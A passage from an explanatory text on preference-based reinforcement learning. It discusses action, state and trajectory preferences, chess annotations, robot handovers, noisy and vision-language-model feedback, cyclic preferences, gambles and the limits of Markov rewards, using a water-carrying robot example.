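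*Action preferences* demand the most from the expert because she has to foresee the consequences of each action, including what the robot will do later. To choose between the first step towards route A and the first step towards route B, she must already know that A ends in a spill. If her answers account for all the consequences, an agent that takes the preferred action in every state follows the best policy, so the algorithm only has to generalise to states she was never asked about. Fürnkranz and colleagues make the expert's task easier by letting her compare roll-outs, in which the robot takes each action and then follows a fixed policy.

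She could instead judge only the immediate effect, but such short-term answers are hard to combine. Suppose turning left at a fork brings the robot closer to the kitchen, so she prefers left. Further along the left-hand passage the floor is slippery, and there she prefers a slow step to a fast one. An agent that follows both answers turns left, crosses the slippery floor slowly and may still spill the water. Whether it should have turned right depends on how the progress made at the fork compares with the risk further on. The agent cannot work this out from her answers, because each only ranks actions within a single state. A standard agent can make this trade with numeric rewards, because it can add them across states. Wirth and colleagues report that two earlier groups studying advice also found feedback about immediate effects hard to use, and that agents did better with judgements about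 the long term.

*State preferences* are slightly easier to give because the expert doesn't have to consider separate actions, though she must still estimate how things will turn out from each state. To use her answer, the algorithm needs information about which actions lead to which states. Short-term state preferences are ambiguous too. If she prefers a dry hall to a wet corridor and the kitchen to both, her preferences don't show whether one step through the corridor is worse than ten extra steps through the hall.

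With *trajectory preferences*, the expert can compare whole trips by their outcomes. This is the least demanding type for her and the most widely used. The algorithm then has to work out which steps led to her preference, a problem known as *credit assignment*. It also has to distinguish a better policy from a luckier starting position. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless showed people clips from different moments of play and relied on instructions to deal with the problem. Akrour reports that these instructions told people to judge the actions in a clip rather than the situation, such as how many lives the player had left. The expert therefore does part of the algorithm's work, because she has to imagine how well someone else would have played from the same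 position.

### Chess experts who never met the agent

Chess has an unusual supply of expert judgements because large databases hold professional games that experts have annotated with standard symbols. Fürnkranz and colleagues list six symbols for moves, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. Seven more symbols grade positions, from a decisive advantage for White, through equal chances, to a decisive advantage for Black, and an eighth marks a position as unclear.

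These grades are not rewards. A player with "the upper hand" is better off than one who is merely "better", but the symbols give no indication of how many more games she should expect to win. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, therefore converted the grades into preferences. In one annotated game that Wirth and colleagues reproduce, the annotator considers three replies that Black could have played. A pawn move to a5 is dubious, capturing on c2 with the queen is a mistake, and capturing there with the knight loses. This gives three action preferences at once:

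pawn move ≻ queen capture, queen capture ≻ knight capture, pawn move ≻ knight capture

The annotator also grades the positions at the end of such variations, which gives state preferences.

Fürnkranz and colleagues explain why merging the two kinds of symbol fails, even though good moves tend to lead to good positions. A position's grade reflects everything that has happened up to that point, whereas a move's grade concerns what can be expected from there on. An excellent move may be the only way to escape immediate defeat and still leave the player in trouble, while a bad move may miss a forced checkmate but preserve a comfortable advantage.

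The learner's task was to find a utility function for positions. It described every position by 15 numbers, called *features*, and computed the utility as a weighted sum:

U(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w₁₅f₁₅(s)

Each preference s₁ ≻ s₂ then constrains the weights, because U(s₁) − U(s₂) should be positive. For example, if one feature counts pawns and the positions differ only by an extra pawn in s₁, that feature's weight should be positive. Once the agent has the weights, it needs no further training to play. The rules of chess determine the position after each move, so the agent picks the move whose resulting position has the highest utility.

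Wirth and Fürnkranz continued the work in a journal article, *On Learning from Game Annotations* (2015). According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, the learned function performed almost as well as a nearly optimal one written by hand. The best results took 2.12 million preferences, or about 141,000 for each of the 15 weights. The survey considers the method useful because huge numbers of noisy preferences are easy to obtain in such domains, and recommends it mainly for finding a starting point that other methods can refine.

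The annotators acted more like raters than like experts making comparisons. They graded moves and positions for human readers, and the researchers later derived comparisons from those grades. This avoids having to decide how far apart two grades are, but, as with ratings, pairing positions that different people graded requires assuming that both meant the same thing by "better". The agent learned from a fixed batch of data, so it also could not ask about positions from its own play.

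### The person who takes the bottle

In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016), Kupcsik and others trained a robot arm to hand someone a bottle of water and let the receiver judge the result. The receiver might be sitting, walking or running, and the robot had to make the handover comfortable in each case.

In a handover, the robot approaches, the two sides signal where they will meet, and the object changes hands. The study concentrated on the last stage. If the robot holds on too stiffly, a runner has to wrench the bottle away, and if it lets go too easily, the bottle may fall. The agent could adjust the stiffness of the robot's arm and the path of its hand.

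Wirth and colleagues describe how the loop worked:

1. The robot performed several handovers with different settings.
2. The receiver stated which she preferred, and could also score a handover from 1 to 10.
3. The learner fitted a function that predicted her evaluation from the robot's settings, including how uncertain each prediction was.
4. It searched this function for better settings, taking into account how the person was moving, and the robot tried them.

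The search in the last step used no further handovers because the learner could evaluate new settings with the fitted function alone. This matters when each trial requires a person to run past a robot and take a bottle from it.

The evaluation, averaged over five trials, improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Wirth and colleagues add that it is unclear how many preferences were used and how close the learned handover came to the best possible one. The limitations stated in the 2016 study include that it tested a single object with a small number of people, and that the policy ignores how the receiver reacts during the handover.

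Combining scores with comparisons worked better than using either alone, plausibly because each provides information the other lacks. If the robot makes two terrible handovers, a comparison identifies the less terrible one, but only low scores show that both are bad. Wirth and colleagues regard the result as preliminary and ask for more experiments with human subjects.

In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) later trained a robot on 1,000 recorded handovers between people and refined it with preference learning. In user studies, handovers were faster and more comfortable when the robot adjusted to the receiver's movements than when it planned for a stationary receiver. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference learning.

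### How much expertise comparing requires

The person receiving the bottle only has to notice how the handover felt, and she is the best judge of that. She does not need to know how stiff the arm should be. Cases like this support the common claim that preference-based learning needs very little expertise from the user. Answering is also quick. Hired workers in the 2017 experiments took a few seconds to answer a question about a short clip. At four seconds each, 500 answers take about 33 minutes.

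In a study by Jain and others, a simulated robot moved household objects, for example carrying a glass of water near a laptop, and users corrected it by picking the best of five proposed trajectories. Wirth and colleagues report that after 20 rounds of feedback, the learned utility function's top choices earned between 0.78 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, depending on the type of task. These results were measured against an expert's scores for 2,100 trajectories.

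But someone had already decided which features of a trajectory the utility function could use. The chess learner likewise started with 15 features chosen by its designers, and the handover robot with a small set of adjustable settings. Much expertise goes into these choices. If no feature recorded whether the glass was near the laptop, no number of comparisons could teach the robot to keep them apart. Wirth and colleagues conclude that the methods of their time needed either many preferences or well-defined features, and that defining the features takes expert knowledge.

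Deep neural networks can learn their own features, but they need more answers from the expert. On standard small test problems, the leading methods in the 2017 survey needed only 5 to 40 preferences. Akrour estimates that methods based on deep networks need over 500, and calls this unrealistic. Half an hour of comparing clips may be acceptable for a paid worker, but Akrour's own project aims to help farmers decide when to plant, water and fertilise. Comparing two growing seasons takes much more thought than comparing two-second clips. Several people can share the work, as they did in the 2017 experiments, but the agent then learns a mixture of their preferences and no longer fits any one user.

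There is little evidence about how well people make these comparisons. Studies of robots and simulated control tasks provide more information about how quickly people answer than about how often two judges agree, or whether a person is more consistent when comparing than when scoring. In 2024 Akrour noted that research still relied mostly on simulated users, and that little was known about how closely they resemble real ones.

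Liu and colleagues, for example, used a program that compared hidden returns, never made a mistake and skipped any pair whose returns were too close. In one task, a simulated robot scratched a person's itch, and the program preferred trajectories that brought the arm close to the itch without pressing too hard. Somebody therefore had to define a good scratch to run the experiment, which is work that preferences are meant to replace. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human answers and the lack of noisy answers among their limitations.

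Such experiments test whether an algorithm can recover a formula from comparisons, not whether people find the comparisons easy.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Researchers often imitate human error by reversing a fixed share of a simulated expert's answers at random. These mistakes are fairly easy to correct by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

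Real mistakes probably depend on what the expert sees. Suppose the robot leaves a small puddle behind a door, and an expert watching on camera misses it in 80 per cent of viewings. If the agent asks her five times, the majority answer will be wrong about 94 per cent of the time, so repeating the question makes an error more likely.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study errors of this sort. They write N(τ₁, τ₂) for the probability that the expert's answer to a particular pair is reversed. If T is the probability that a perfect judge would prefer τ₁, the real expert prefers it with probability

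T · (1 − N) + (1 − T) · N

N is constant when mistakes are purely random. Li and colleagues instead let N depend on the pair of trajectories. In one version, mistakes are more likely when the two trajectories are similar. In another, the experimenters reverse the answers for pairs to which the learner's current utility function assigns nearly equal returns.

They tested RIME, a method designed to filter out mistakes by comparing each answer with the current utility function's prediction. It keeps answers that fit the prediction and can reverse those that strongly contradict it. The table gives the average final return of a simulated running cheetah trained with RIME.

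| Which answers were wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Those about similar trajectories | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Those with nearly equal predicted returns | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mixture of the last two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Mistakes about similar trajectories did only moderate harm, presumably because similar behaviour usually has similar value. Mistakes did the most harm where the utility function's prediction was close to 50–50. No answer can strongly contradict such a prediction, so the filter had no basis for flagging the wrong ones.

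The pattern was less clear elsewhere. When a simulated figure learned to walk, mistakes made when predicted returns were nearly equal did less harm than random mistakes at every error rate up to 30 per cent. Each average comes from five runs, which varied widely. Methods without a filter often did better than RIME, which came first in 6 per cent of the cheetah comparisons and 37 per cent of the walking ones.

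The most damaging errors, those on pairs the learner is unsure about, are also the least realistic. An expert doesn't know which pairs these are, so she could make such errors only if she found the same pairs difficult. Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often people make the simulated errors.

An expert can also be mistaken about the goal itself. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence with two numbers, β and λ. β works like the factor m in the Bradley–Terry model and sets how consistently she follows her own view, while λ sets how close that view is to the truth. Her version of each weight in the reward function comes from a normal distribution centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1/λ.

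In the water example, suppose the true spill penalty is 15, so route C is better than route A by 1, and the rater is unsure only about the penalty. With λ = 0.5, her estimate has a standard deviation of 2 and a 31 per cent chance of falling below 14, which would make her prefer route A, the one that spills. With λ = 2, the chance is about 2 per cent. A second rater believes the penalty is 13, so she thinks A is better by 1. She picks A in 73 per cent of comparisons if β is 1 and in 95 per cent if β is 3, so she is wrong more often when she chooses more carefully. More answers from her would reveal her estimate of the penalty more precisely, but not the error in it.

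Agnihotri and colleagues studied agents that start from a fixed set of a rater's answers and then ask further questions. An agent that knew the rater's competence learned a substantially better policy than one that did not. In practice someone would have to measure that competence, and measuring λ requires a source of truth other than the rater.

### "Equal" and "cannot compare"

An expert who has to choose between two similar trajectories may guess, so many systems let her call them equal. The learner then records the answer as 0.5, halfway between a win for one and a win for the other. Some researchers drop such pairs instead. Li and colleagues do so because they think neutral answers don't help the learner tell good behaviour from bad.

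In the water example, however, a neutral answer is informative. If the expert is indifferent between routes A and C, the spill penalty is exactly 14, whereas a strict preference would show only whether it is above or below 14. People rarely identify perfect ties, so in practice "equal" will mean "close", but that still limits the penalty from both sides.

"Cannot compare" is a different answer, and recording it as 0.5 would be a mistake. If the expert who refuses to trade dry floors for time gave this answer about A and C and it was recorded as 0.5, the learner would again conclude that p is 14, although she has rejected any such number. Wirth and colleagues found only one approach that handled incomparable trajectories, and it treated them as equal. None of the methods that learn a utility function could offer the expert a set of policies, each best in its own way. Wirth and colleagues suggest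 learning a utility with several dimensions, such as one for time and one for dry floors.

Chess annotators use one symbol for equal chances and another for an unclear position, and only the first belongs on the scale from good to bad.

### Vision-language models as experts

A *vision-language model* is a neural network that can answer questions about images in ordinary language. Researchers have begun to use these models as experts in place of people. The designer describes the goal in words, the agent submits two images of its behaviour, and the model picks the one that better matches the goal.

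The main attraction is the price of an answer. A model doesn't tire, and it can rank several images in one go, where a person may struggle to put five similar scenes in order. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images at a time. They fitted a utility function with the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the expert picks the best item, then the best of the remainder, and so on. For the three routes,

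Pr(B ≻ C ≻ A) = e^U(B) / (e^U(B) + e^U(C) + e^U(A)) × e^U(C) / (e^U(C) + e^U(A))

With a spill penalty of 15, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is 0.73, so the expert gives the correct ranking about 73 per cent of the time. A single query that asks the expert to rank five items yields ten pairwise preferences.

The model judged single images, so it supplied state preferences. Such preferences normally require the expert to estimate what will happen next. Katkuri and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks in which progress is visible, such as how far a drawer is open, and asking the model to rank images by progress.

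A simulated robot arm learned three tasks, with five training runs for each method and four queries in each of 182 rounds. At opening a drawer, agents trained on pairs succeeded in 89 per cent of tests, the same as the best ranking method. An oracle baseline, which did not depend on the model's judgement, reached 86 per cent. At closing a door, pairs led to 39 per cent success, the best ranking method to 54 and the oracle to 100. At pressing a button, the figures were 38, 45 and 88 per cent, in the same order. The ranking results are inflated because they are the best of six settings, and success varied so much between runs that the study does not establish an advantage over pairs. On the door and button tasks, the oracle's lead over both methods is much larger than the difference between them.

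Katkuri and colleagues also had to help the model by trying various camera positions and making the robot transparent in the images so that it would not block the view. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in preliminary tests. Much of the human expertise has therefore moved to the people who choose the task, describe it and place the camera.

Li and colleagues measured how often such models make mistakes. On a task where a cart balances a pole, three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, from smallest to largest, gave the wrong answer in 46, 7 and 0.8 per cent of comparisons. When a robot arm had to push a football into a goal, the rates were 46, 36 and 30 per cent, and the agent did not learn to score with any version. One difficulty was that the goal sometimes hid most of the ball, which could mislead a human judge too.

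The smallest version was wrong about the pole almost half the time, yet its agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the experimenters reversed the same share of answers at random. Li and colleagues say this is because most of its mistakes were about nearly identical images. The larger versions' agents did somewhat worse than agents trained with equally frequent random errors, though each of those results comes from a single run.

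## When comparisons can replace numeric rewards

A robot that hears B ≻ A and C ≻ A can learn enough about the spill penalty to choose route B, although nobody ever gives it a number. The general claim behind this example is that an agent that knows which of any two trajectories the expert prefers can find the same best policy as an agent that receives rewards. The claim rests on five premises:

1. The expert can compare any two trajectories.
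2. Her preferences do not run in circles.
3. A ranking of trajectories is enough to rank policies.
4. Her judgement of a trajectory is a sum of judgements of its steps.
5. Whatever the comparisons leave undetermined makes no difference to the best policy.

All five hold for the robot with three routes if the expert has a fixed trade-off between time and spills. Each can fail in other settings, and a ranking of trajectories is not enough when the outcome of a route depends on chance.

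### Trajectories that the expert cannot compare

An expert who refuses to trade dry floors for time cannot rank route A against B or C. Recording these pairs as ties leads to a contradiction. A tie between A and B implies that the spill penalty p is 6, but a tie between A and C implies that it is 14. The two ties also imply that B and C are equally good, but she prefers B because it is quicker and no wetter.

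A numeric reward also puts every pair of trajectories in order. A designer who sets p to 10 has weighed floors against time, even if she doesn't believe in that weighting. Switching back to rewards would therefore hide the expert's refusal to rank some trajectories without resolving it.

The alternative is to accept a partial order and no longer require a single best policy. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a version of utility theory without the assumption of comparability has existed since 1962. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy is better than it, so several can be optimal at once. Removing these policies and repeating the test gives a second tier, then a third. For the uncompromising expert, routes A and B form the top tier and C the second, so a person still has to choose between A and B.

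### Preferences that run in circles

A utility function can represent an expert's preferences only if they are *transitive*: an expert who prefers B to C and C to A must also prefer B to A. An expert can compare every pair of trajectories and still say B ≻ C, C ≻ A and A ≻ B. A utility function would then need U(B) > U(C) > U(A) > U(B), which is impossible. Wirth and colleagues omit this condition when they state that a utility function always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable. They cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem, which also requires transitivity.

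When one person's answers form a circle, it is tempting to blame a mistake. Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences, and Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe whether individuals really have such preferences as a long-standing research question. But a group can produce a circle without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three people share the kitchen:

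- The cleaner wants a dry floor first and speed second, so she ranks the routes B ≻ C ≻ A.
- The nurse works nights and sleeps beside route B. He wants quiet first and a dry floor second, so he ranks them C ≻ A ≻ B.
- The cook cares only about speed and ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C.

If the robot puts each question to the cleaner, the cook or the nurse at random, it gets the answer B ≻ C two times out of three, because the cleaner and the cook both prefer B to C. It gets C ≻ A (from the cleaner and the nurse) and A ≻ B (from the nurse and the cook) equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these answers gives all three routes the same utility, so it predicts an even split on every question, although the household actually divides two to one each time. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that models of this kind impose transitivity on the answers whether or not the answers are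 transitive.

One reply is to stop looking for a utility function and look for a policy that holds its own against every other policy. Let W(π, π′) be the probability that the expert prefers a trajectory from π to one from π′:

W(π, π′) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · Pr(τ′ | π′) · ρ(τ ≻ τ′), summed over all pairs of trajectories

The agent then seeks the policy π with the highest worst-case win rate, which means the largest value of W(π, π′) against whichever rival π′ does best against it. For the household, a policy that always takes route B has a worst case of 1/3, against a policy that always takes A. A policy that chooses each route a third of the time does better. Against a rival that always takes B, and counting a comparison of B with itself as a half, its win rate is

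1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2

The result is the same against A, C and any mixture of them. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because a rival could copy it.

This turns learning into a game between two policies, each trying to win the comparison. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching, and here both players use the mixed policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this mixed policy the *minimax winner* and note that one always exists, even when preferences form circles. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game has exactly one equilibrium when policies are penalized for straying from a fixed reference policy.

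The mixed policy is also less sensitive to small changes in whose preferences are collected. Munos and colleagues consider three possible answers and three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores one answer slightly higher, and the trained policy gives only that answer. If the group is slightly larger, the policy gives only a different one. The equilibrium policy hardly changes, giving the three answers about 34, 34 and 31 per cent of the time when the first group is 31 per cent of people instead of a third. Swamy and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained agents on the combined preferences of conflicting groups. The agent with a reward model always settled on a deterministic policy, while their method consistently found the minimax winner.

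However, this reply changes the goal of learning. The mixed policy wets the kitchen floor on a third of its trips, which may be a fair compromise or may please nobody. The calculation includes how many people prefer each route but not how strongly, so the cook's wish to save a few steps counts as much as the cleaner's wish to avoid a flood.

### When outcomes depend on chance

Suppose now that a single expert has complete and transitive preferences, and that the short route is slippery only some of the time. Let D stand for a dry trip of six steps (it replaces the slippery route of that name in the earlier example), and let A stand, as before, for a wet one. The robot has two policies. The risky policy takes the short route, which gives D with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3. The safe policy always takes route B. The risky policy's expected return is

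0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−6 − p) = −6 − 0.3p

| | Return if p = 15 | Return if p = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| D: 6 steps, dry | −6 | −6 |
| B: 12 steps, dry | −12 | −12 |
| C: 20 steps, dry | −20 | −20 |
| A: 6 steps, wet | −21 | −36 |
| Risky policy (average) | −10.5 | −15 |
| Safe policy | −12 | −12 |

The order of the trajectories is D ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A in both columns. An expert who never makes mistakes would therefore give the same answer to each question about these four trajectories whether her penalty is 15 or 30. But the risky policy is better at 15 and worse at 30, with the change at 20, so the robot cannot learn which policy to choose from these answers, however many it collects.

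*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) uses a similar example in a proof. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Winning is better than the safe result, and the safe result is better than losing, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. But the safe action is better on average if a win is worth 9, and the risky one is better if it is worth 11. In utility theory, comparisons of outcomes give an *ordinal* utility, which contains only their order, whereas choosing under risk requires a *cardinal* utility, which also contains the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

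Maximising the win rate does not avoid the problem. The risky policy beats the safe one in 70 per cent of comparisons at either penalty, because D beats B and B beats A. A robot that maximised its worst-case win rate would take the slippery route even if a spill were as bad as a thousand extra steps. Swamy and colleagues say that the minimax winner is the same as the optimal policy when a reward function explains the preferences. For this to hold here, the reward would have to explain preferences between whole policies, but it explains only preferences between single trips. Munos and colleagues also warn that maximising reward and maximising preference can produce different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly.

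Differences between the requests a language model receives can cause the same difficulty as chance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always select the most preferred language model from a set of candidates using only ordinal comparisons. Suppose one candidate writes slightly better poems and another avoids a dangerous error in medical advice. Comparisons of their answers show which candidate wins on each request, but not that the medical error matters more. A policy that does well on some trips and badly on others poses the same problem.

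#### Ranking only the clear cases

Fürnkranz and colleagues compare policies by *stochastic dominance*, which uses only the order of the outcomes. One policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one. The probabilities for the robot's two policies are as follows.

| Outcome | Risky policy does at least this well | Safe policy does at least this well |
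|---|---|---|
| D | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |

The risky policy is ahead in the first row and behind in the next two, so neither policy dominates. A short route with an 80 per cent chance of staying dry would dominate one with a 70 per cent chance. When one policy dominates another, every utility function that agrees with the ranking gives it at least as high an average. The rule therefore works without knowing p, but it can't choose between two policies when the choice depends on p.

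Fürnkranz and colleagues generalise the idea to partial orders by asking, for each outcome, how likely the policy is to produce something the expert considers at least as good. In their example, the expert can identify a worst and a best outcome but cannot compare the two in between. One policy produces the worst, the two middle ones and the best with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and a second policy produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first policy's chances of doing at least as well as each outcome are 1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the second's are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first policy's chances are never lower, so it dominates even though the expert cannot rank the middle outcomes.

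#### Asking about gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution was to let people compare gambles as well as certain outcomes. For the robot, a gamble is a policy with a known chance of each kind of trip. Bowling and colleagues set out the four conditions that the expert's preferences must meet:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences between gambles do not run in circles.
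- *Independence*: if she prefers B to C, she also prefers a coin toss between B and A to a coin toss between C and A.
- *Continuity*: since she ranks D above B and B above A, there is some gamble between D and A that she finds exactly as good as B.

If and only if all four conditions hold, there is a utility function for which ranking gambles by their average utility gives the same order as her preferences. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which do not affect the choice of policy.

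Continuity provides a way to measure the penalty. Suppose the expert is indifferent between route B and a gamble that gives D with probability q and A otherwise. Then −12 = −6 − (1 − q)p, and so

p = 6 / (1 − q)

An expert with a penalty of 15 is indifferent at q = 0.6, and an expert with a penalty of 30 is indifferent at q = 0.8. Asking the expert about the gamble with q = 0.7 is enough to choose between the robot's two policies.

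Gambles can also express how strongly the expert prefers one thing to another. Bowling and colleagues show that "A is better than B by as much as C is better than D" is equivalent to being indifferent between two coin tosses, one between A and D and the other between B and C. For example, if the expert finds route C as good as a coin toss between B and A, then C's value is halfway between theirs, and p must be 22.

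The drawback is that an expert cannot see a probability by watching a single trip. She would have to compare batches, such as ten dry trips along route B with ten short trips of which three end in a spill, or understand a stated chance. Independence is also disputed. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that people historically found it implausible, and link it to risk aversion. An expert who values a guaranteed dry floor for its own sake may violate it, and then no average of utilities describes what she wants.

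#### Counting how often she prefers C

The expert's mistakes can also reveal how much better one option is than another. If those mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model with one step as the unit, the robot can infer a penalty of 15 from the expert preferring C to A 73 per cent of the time. With that penalty, the risky policy is the better one.

This works only while she makes mistakes often enough for the robot to count them. She chooses A about once in 150 comparisons when the penalty is 19, where the risky policy is still better, and about once in 1,100 when it is 21, where the safe policy is better. To tell these two penalties apart, the robot would need her to answer the same question hundreds of times, even though the answer seems obvious. At a penalty of 30, she would choose A about once in nine million comparisons, so the robot would learn only that the penalty is large.

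The robot can ask the expert a better question if it can find a suitable trajectory. A dry detour of 26 steps is exactly as bad as a spill when p is 20, so one reliable comparison between them would settle which policy is better. This method measures the penalty in steps, so it requires that every step be equally bad and that the expert accept the same scale when she weighs risks, neither of which the ranking alone establishes.

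Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews work in this field on *distortion*, the factor by which the best achievable average utility exceeds that of the policy chosen from comparisons. If each person answers only one question and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, every method has a worst case in which the distortion is at least about η/2, where η measures how strongly differences in utility affect people's answers. The robot likewise learns less about how strongly an expert prefers one option to another when she almost never errs.

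### From whole trips to single steps

Standard algorithms need a reward for each step, and a *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action. Some clear preferences between trajectories have no such reward. Suppose the hall has two stretches, and on each the robot can keep to the left or the right. The expert doesn't mind which side it chooses but dislikes weaving, so she prefers left–left and right–right to both left–right and right–left. Write l₁ and r₁ for the rewards on the first stretch, and l₂ and r₂ for those on the second. Then

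(l₁ + l₂) + (r₁ + r₂) = (l₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + l₂)

Whatever reward numbers the designer or the learner chooses, the two straight trips together have the same total as the two weaving trips, so the straight trips cannot both score higher than both weaving trips.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a similar example of an agent that must always move in the same direction across a grid, without being told which. They define a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give an efficient method for constructing a suitable reward or determining that none exists. In small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, they tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting. Nearly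 every setting included some sets that no reward could express, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The usual remedy is to put more information in the state. If the state records which side the robot used on the first stretch, the reward on the second can depend on that choice. Bowling and colleagues show that this always works in principle when the four conditions on gambles hold. The reward for a step is then the change in the utility of the whole history, u(history with the step) − u(history without it). But the agent may have to remember everything it has done, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

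For a Markov reward to exist, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. In its simplest form, without discounting, it concerns a step that comes before the rest of a trip, such as a short wait at the tap. The expert must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

- Heads, the robot waits and then takes route B. Tails, it takes route A at once.
- Heads, the robot waits and then takes route A. Tails, it takes route B at once.

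Both tosses give the same chances of a wait and of each route, and differ only in which route the wait precedes. Someone who values a trip as the sum of its parts must therefore be indifferent between them. The expert who dislikes weaving is not, because keeping left at the start is good before another left and bad before a right. With discounting, the condition lets what follows a step count for less, by a factor that can depend on the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when a Markov reward and such a discount factor can represent them.

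The limit also affects the reply to circular preferences. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward can make a random policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, the only optimal one. This is because if several actions are optimal in a state, every mixture of them is optimal too. A reward that made the household's equal mixture of three routes optimal would therefore also make it optimal to take the slippery one every time.

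This does not favour numbers over comparisons, because a designer who writes a Markov reward faces the same limit. An expert can at least say that she prefers the straight trips, and that information is lost only when the learner fits a utility to single steps without the necessary memory. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), some rankings of policies that Markov rewards cannot express can be expressed by reward machines, which keep track of what has already happened, and some by a logic for statements about time. But that logic cannot express some other rankings that Markov rewards can express easily. When nothing is random, it can only sort policies into two classes, so it cannot rank three of them.

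### Judging results or judging decisions

Even if the expert's goal is a sum over steps, she may not judge a short clip by the sum of its rewards, which Knox and colleagues call its *partial return*. Most methods assume that she does. Suppose a robot starts 12 steps from the kitchen with nothing to spill. In one clip it takes two steps towards the kitchen, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each equally often. Most people would surely prefer the clip where the robot heads for the kitchen.

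Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. With V* and Q* for the values under an optimal policy,

regret(segment) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summed over the steps of the segment

When nothing is random, regret equals the value of the starting point minus the sum of the rewards collected and the value of the end point. The robot that moves towards the kitchen finishes 10 steps away, so its regret is −12 − (−2 − 10) = 0. The robot that moves away finishes 14 steps away, so its regret is −12 − (−2 − 14) = 4. In the proposed model, the probability of preferring one clip to another is a logistic function of the difference in their regret, and the clip with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

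The models agree on whole trips that start in the same place, as long as the environment involves no chance. They differ most on short clips, which are what queries usually show, and on trips that involve luck. If p is 15, the risky policy is the right choice, and an expert who judges by regret prefers the slippery route to route B even when the trip ends in a spill. If p is 30, she prefers route B even to a dry trip on the slippery route. The learner can therefore tell from her answers which policy is better, which it couldn't do from a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers of this kind, the learner can always recover a reward with the right optimal policies, whether or not the answers contain random errors.

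But such an expert must already know how slippery the route is and which choice is best on average, which is the hard part of the problem. Comparisons were supposed to spare her from needing to know how to do the task. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes people can recognise good decisions, and that this will be less true where they lack expertise.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people by collecting preferences from online workers who watched a simulated delivery vehicle on a grid of roads. The regret model predicted the answers better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched the people's interests. The task involved no chance, so the result is little evidence of how people judge lucky and unlucky trips. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, depending on their training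 and the wording of the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) builds on this idea by trying to make people's answers fit the model. It also notes that partial return remains attractive because it makes learning simpler.

A learner that assumes the wrong model of how people compare behaviours may still do well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards. The learner then treats each action's *optimal advantage*, Q* − V*, as its reward. This is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the kitchen example, each step towards the goal scores 0 and each step away scores −2. If the learner obtains these numbers exactly, maximising their sum still gives an optimal policy, but a large enough error can change that. If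 every number is too high by more than 1, a step away and a step back have a positive total, so the robot scores more by repeating them forever than by reaching the kitchen.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

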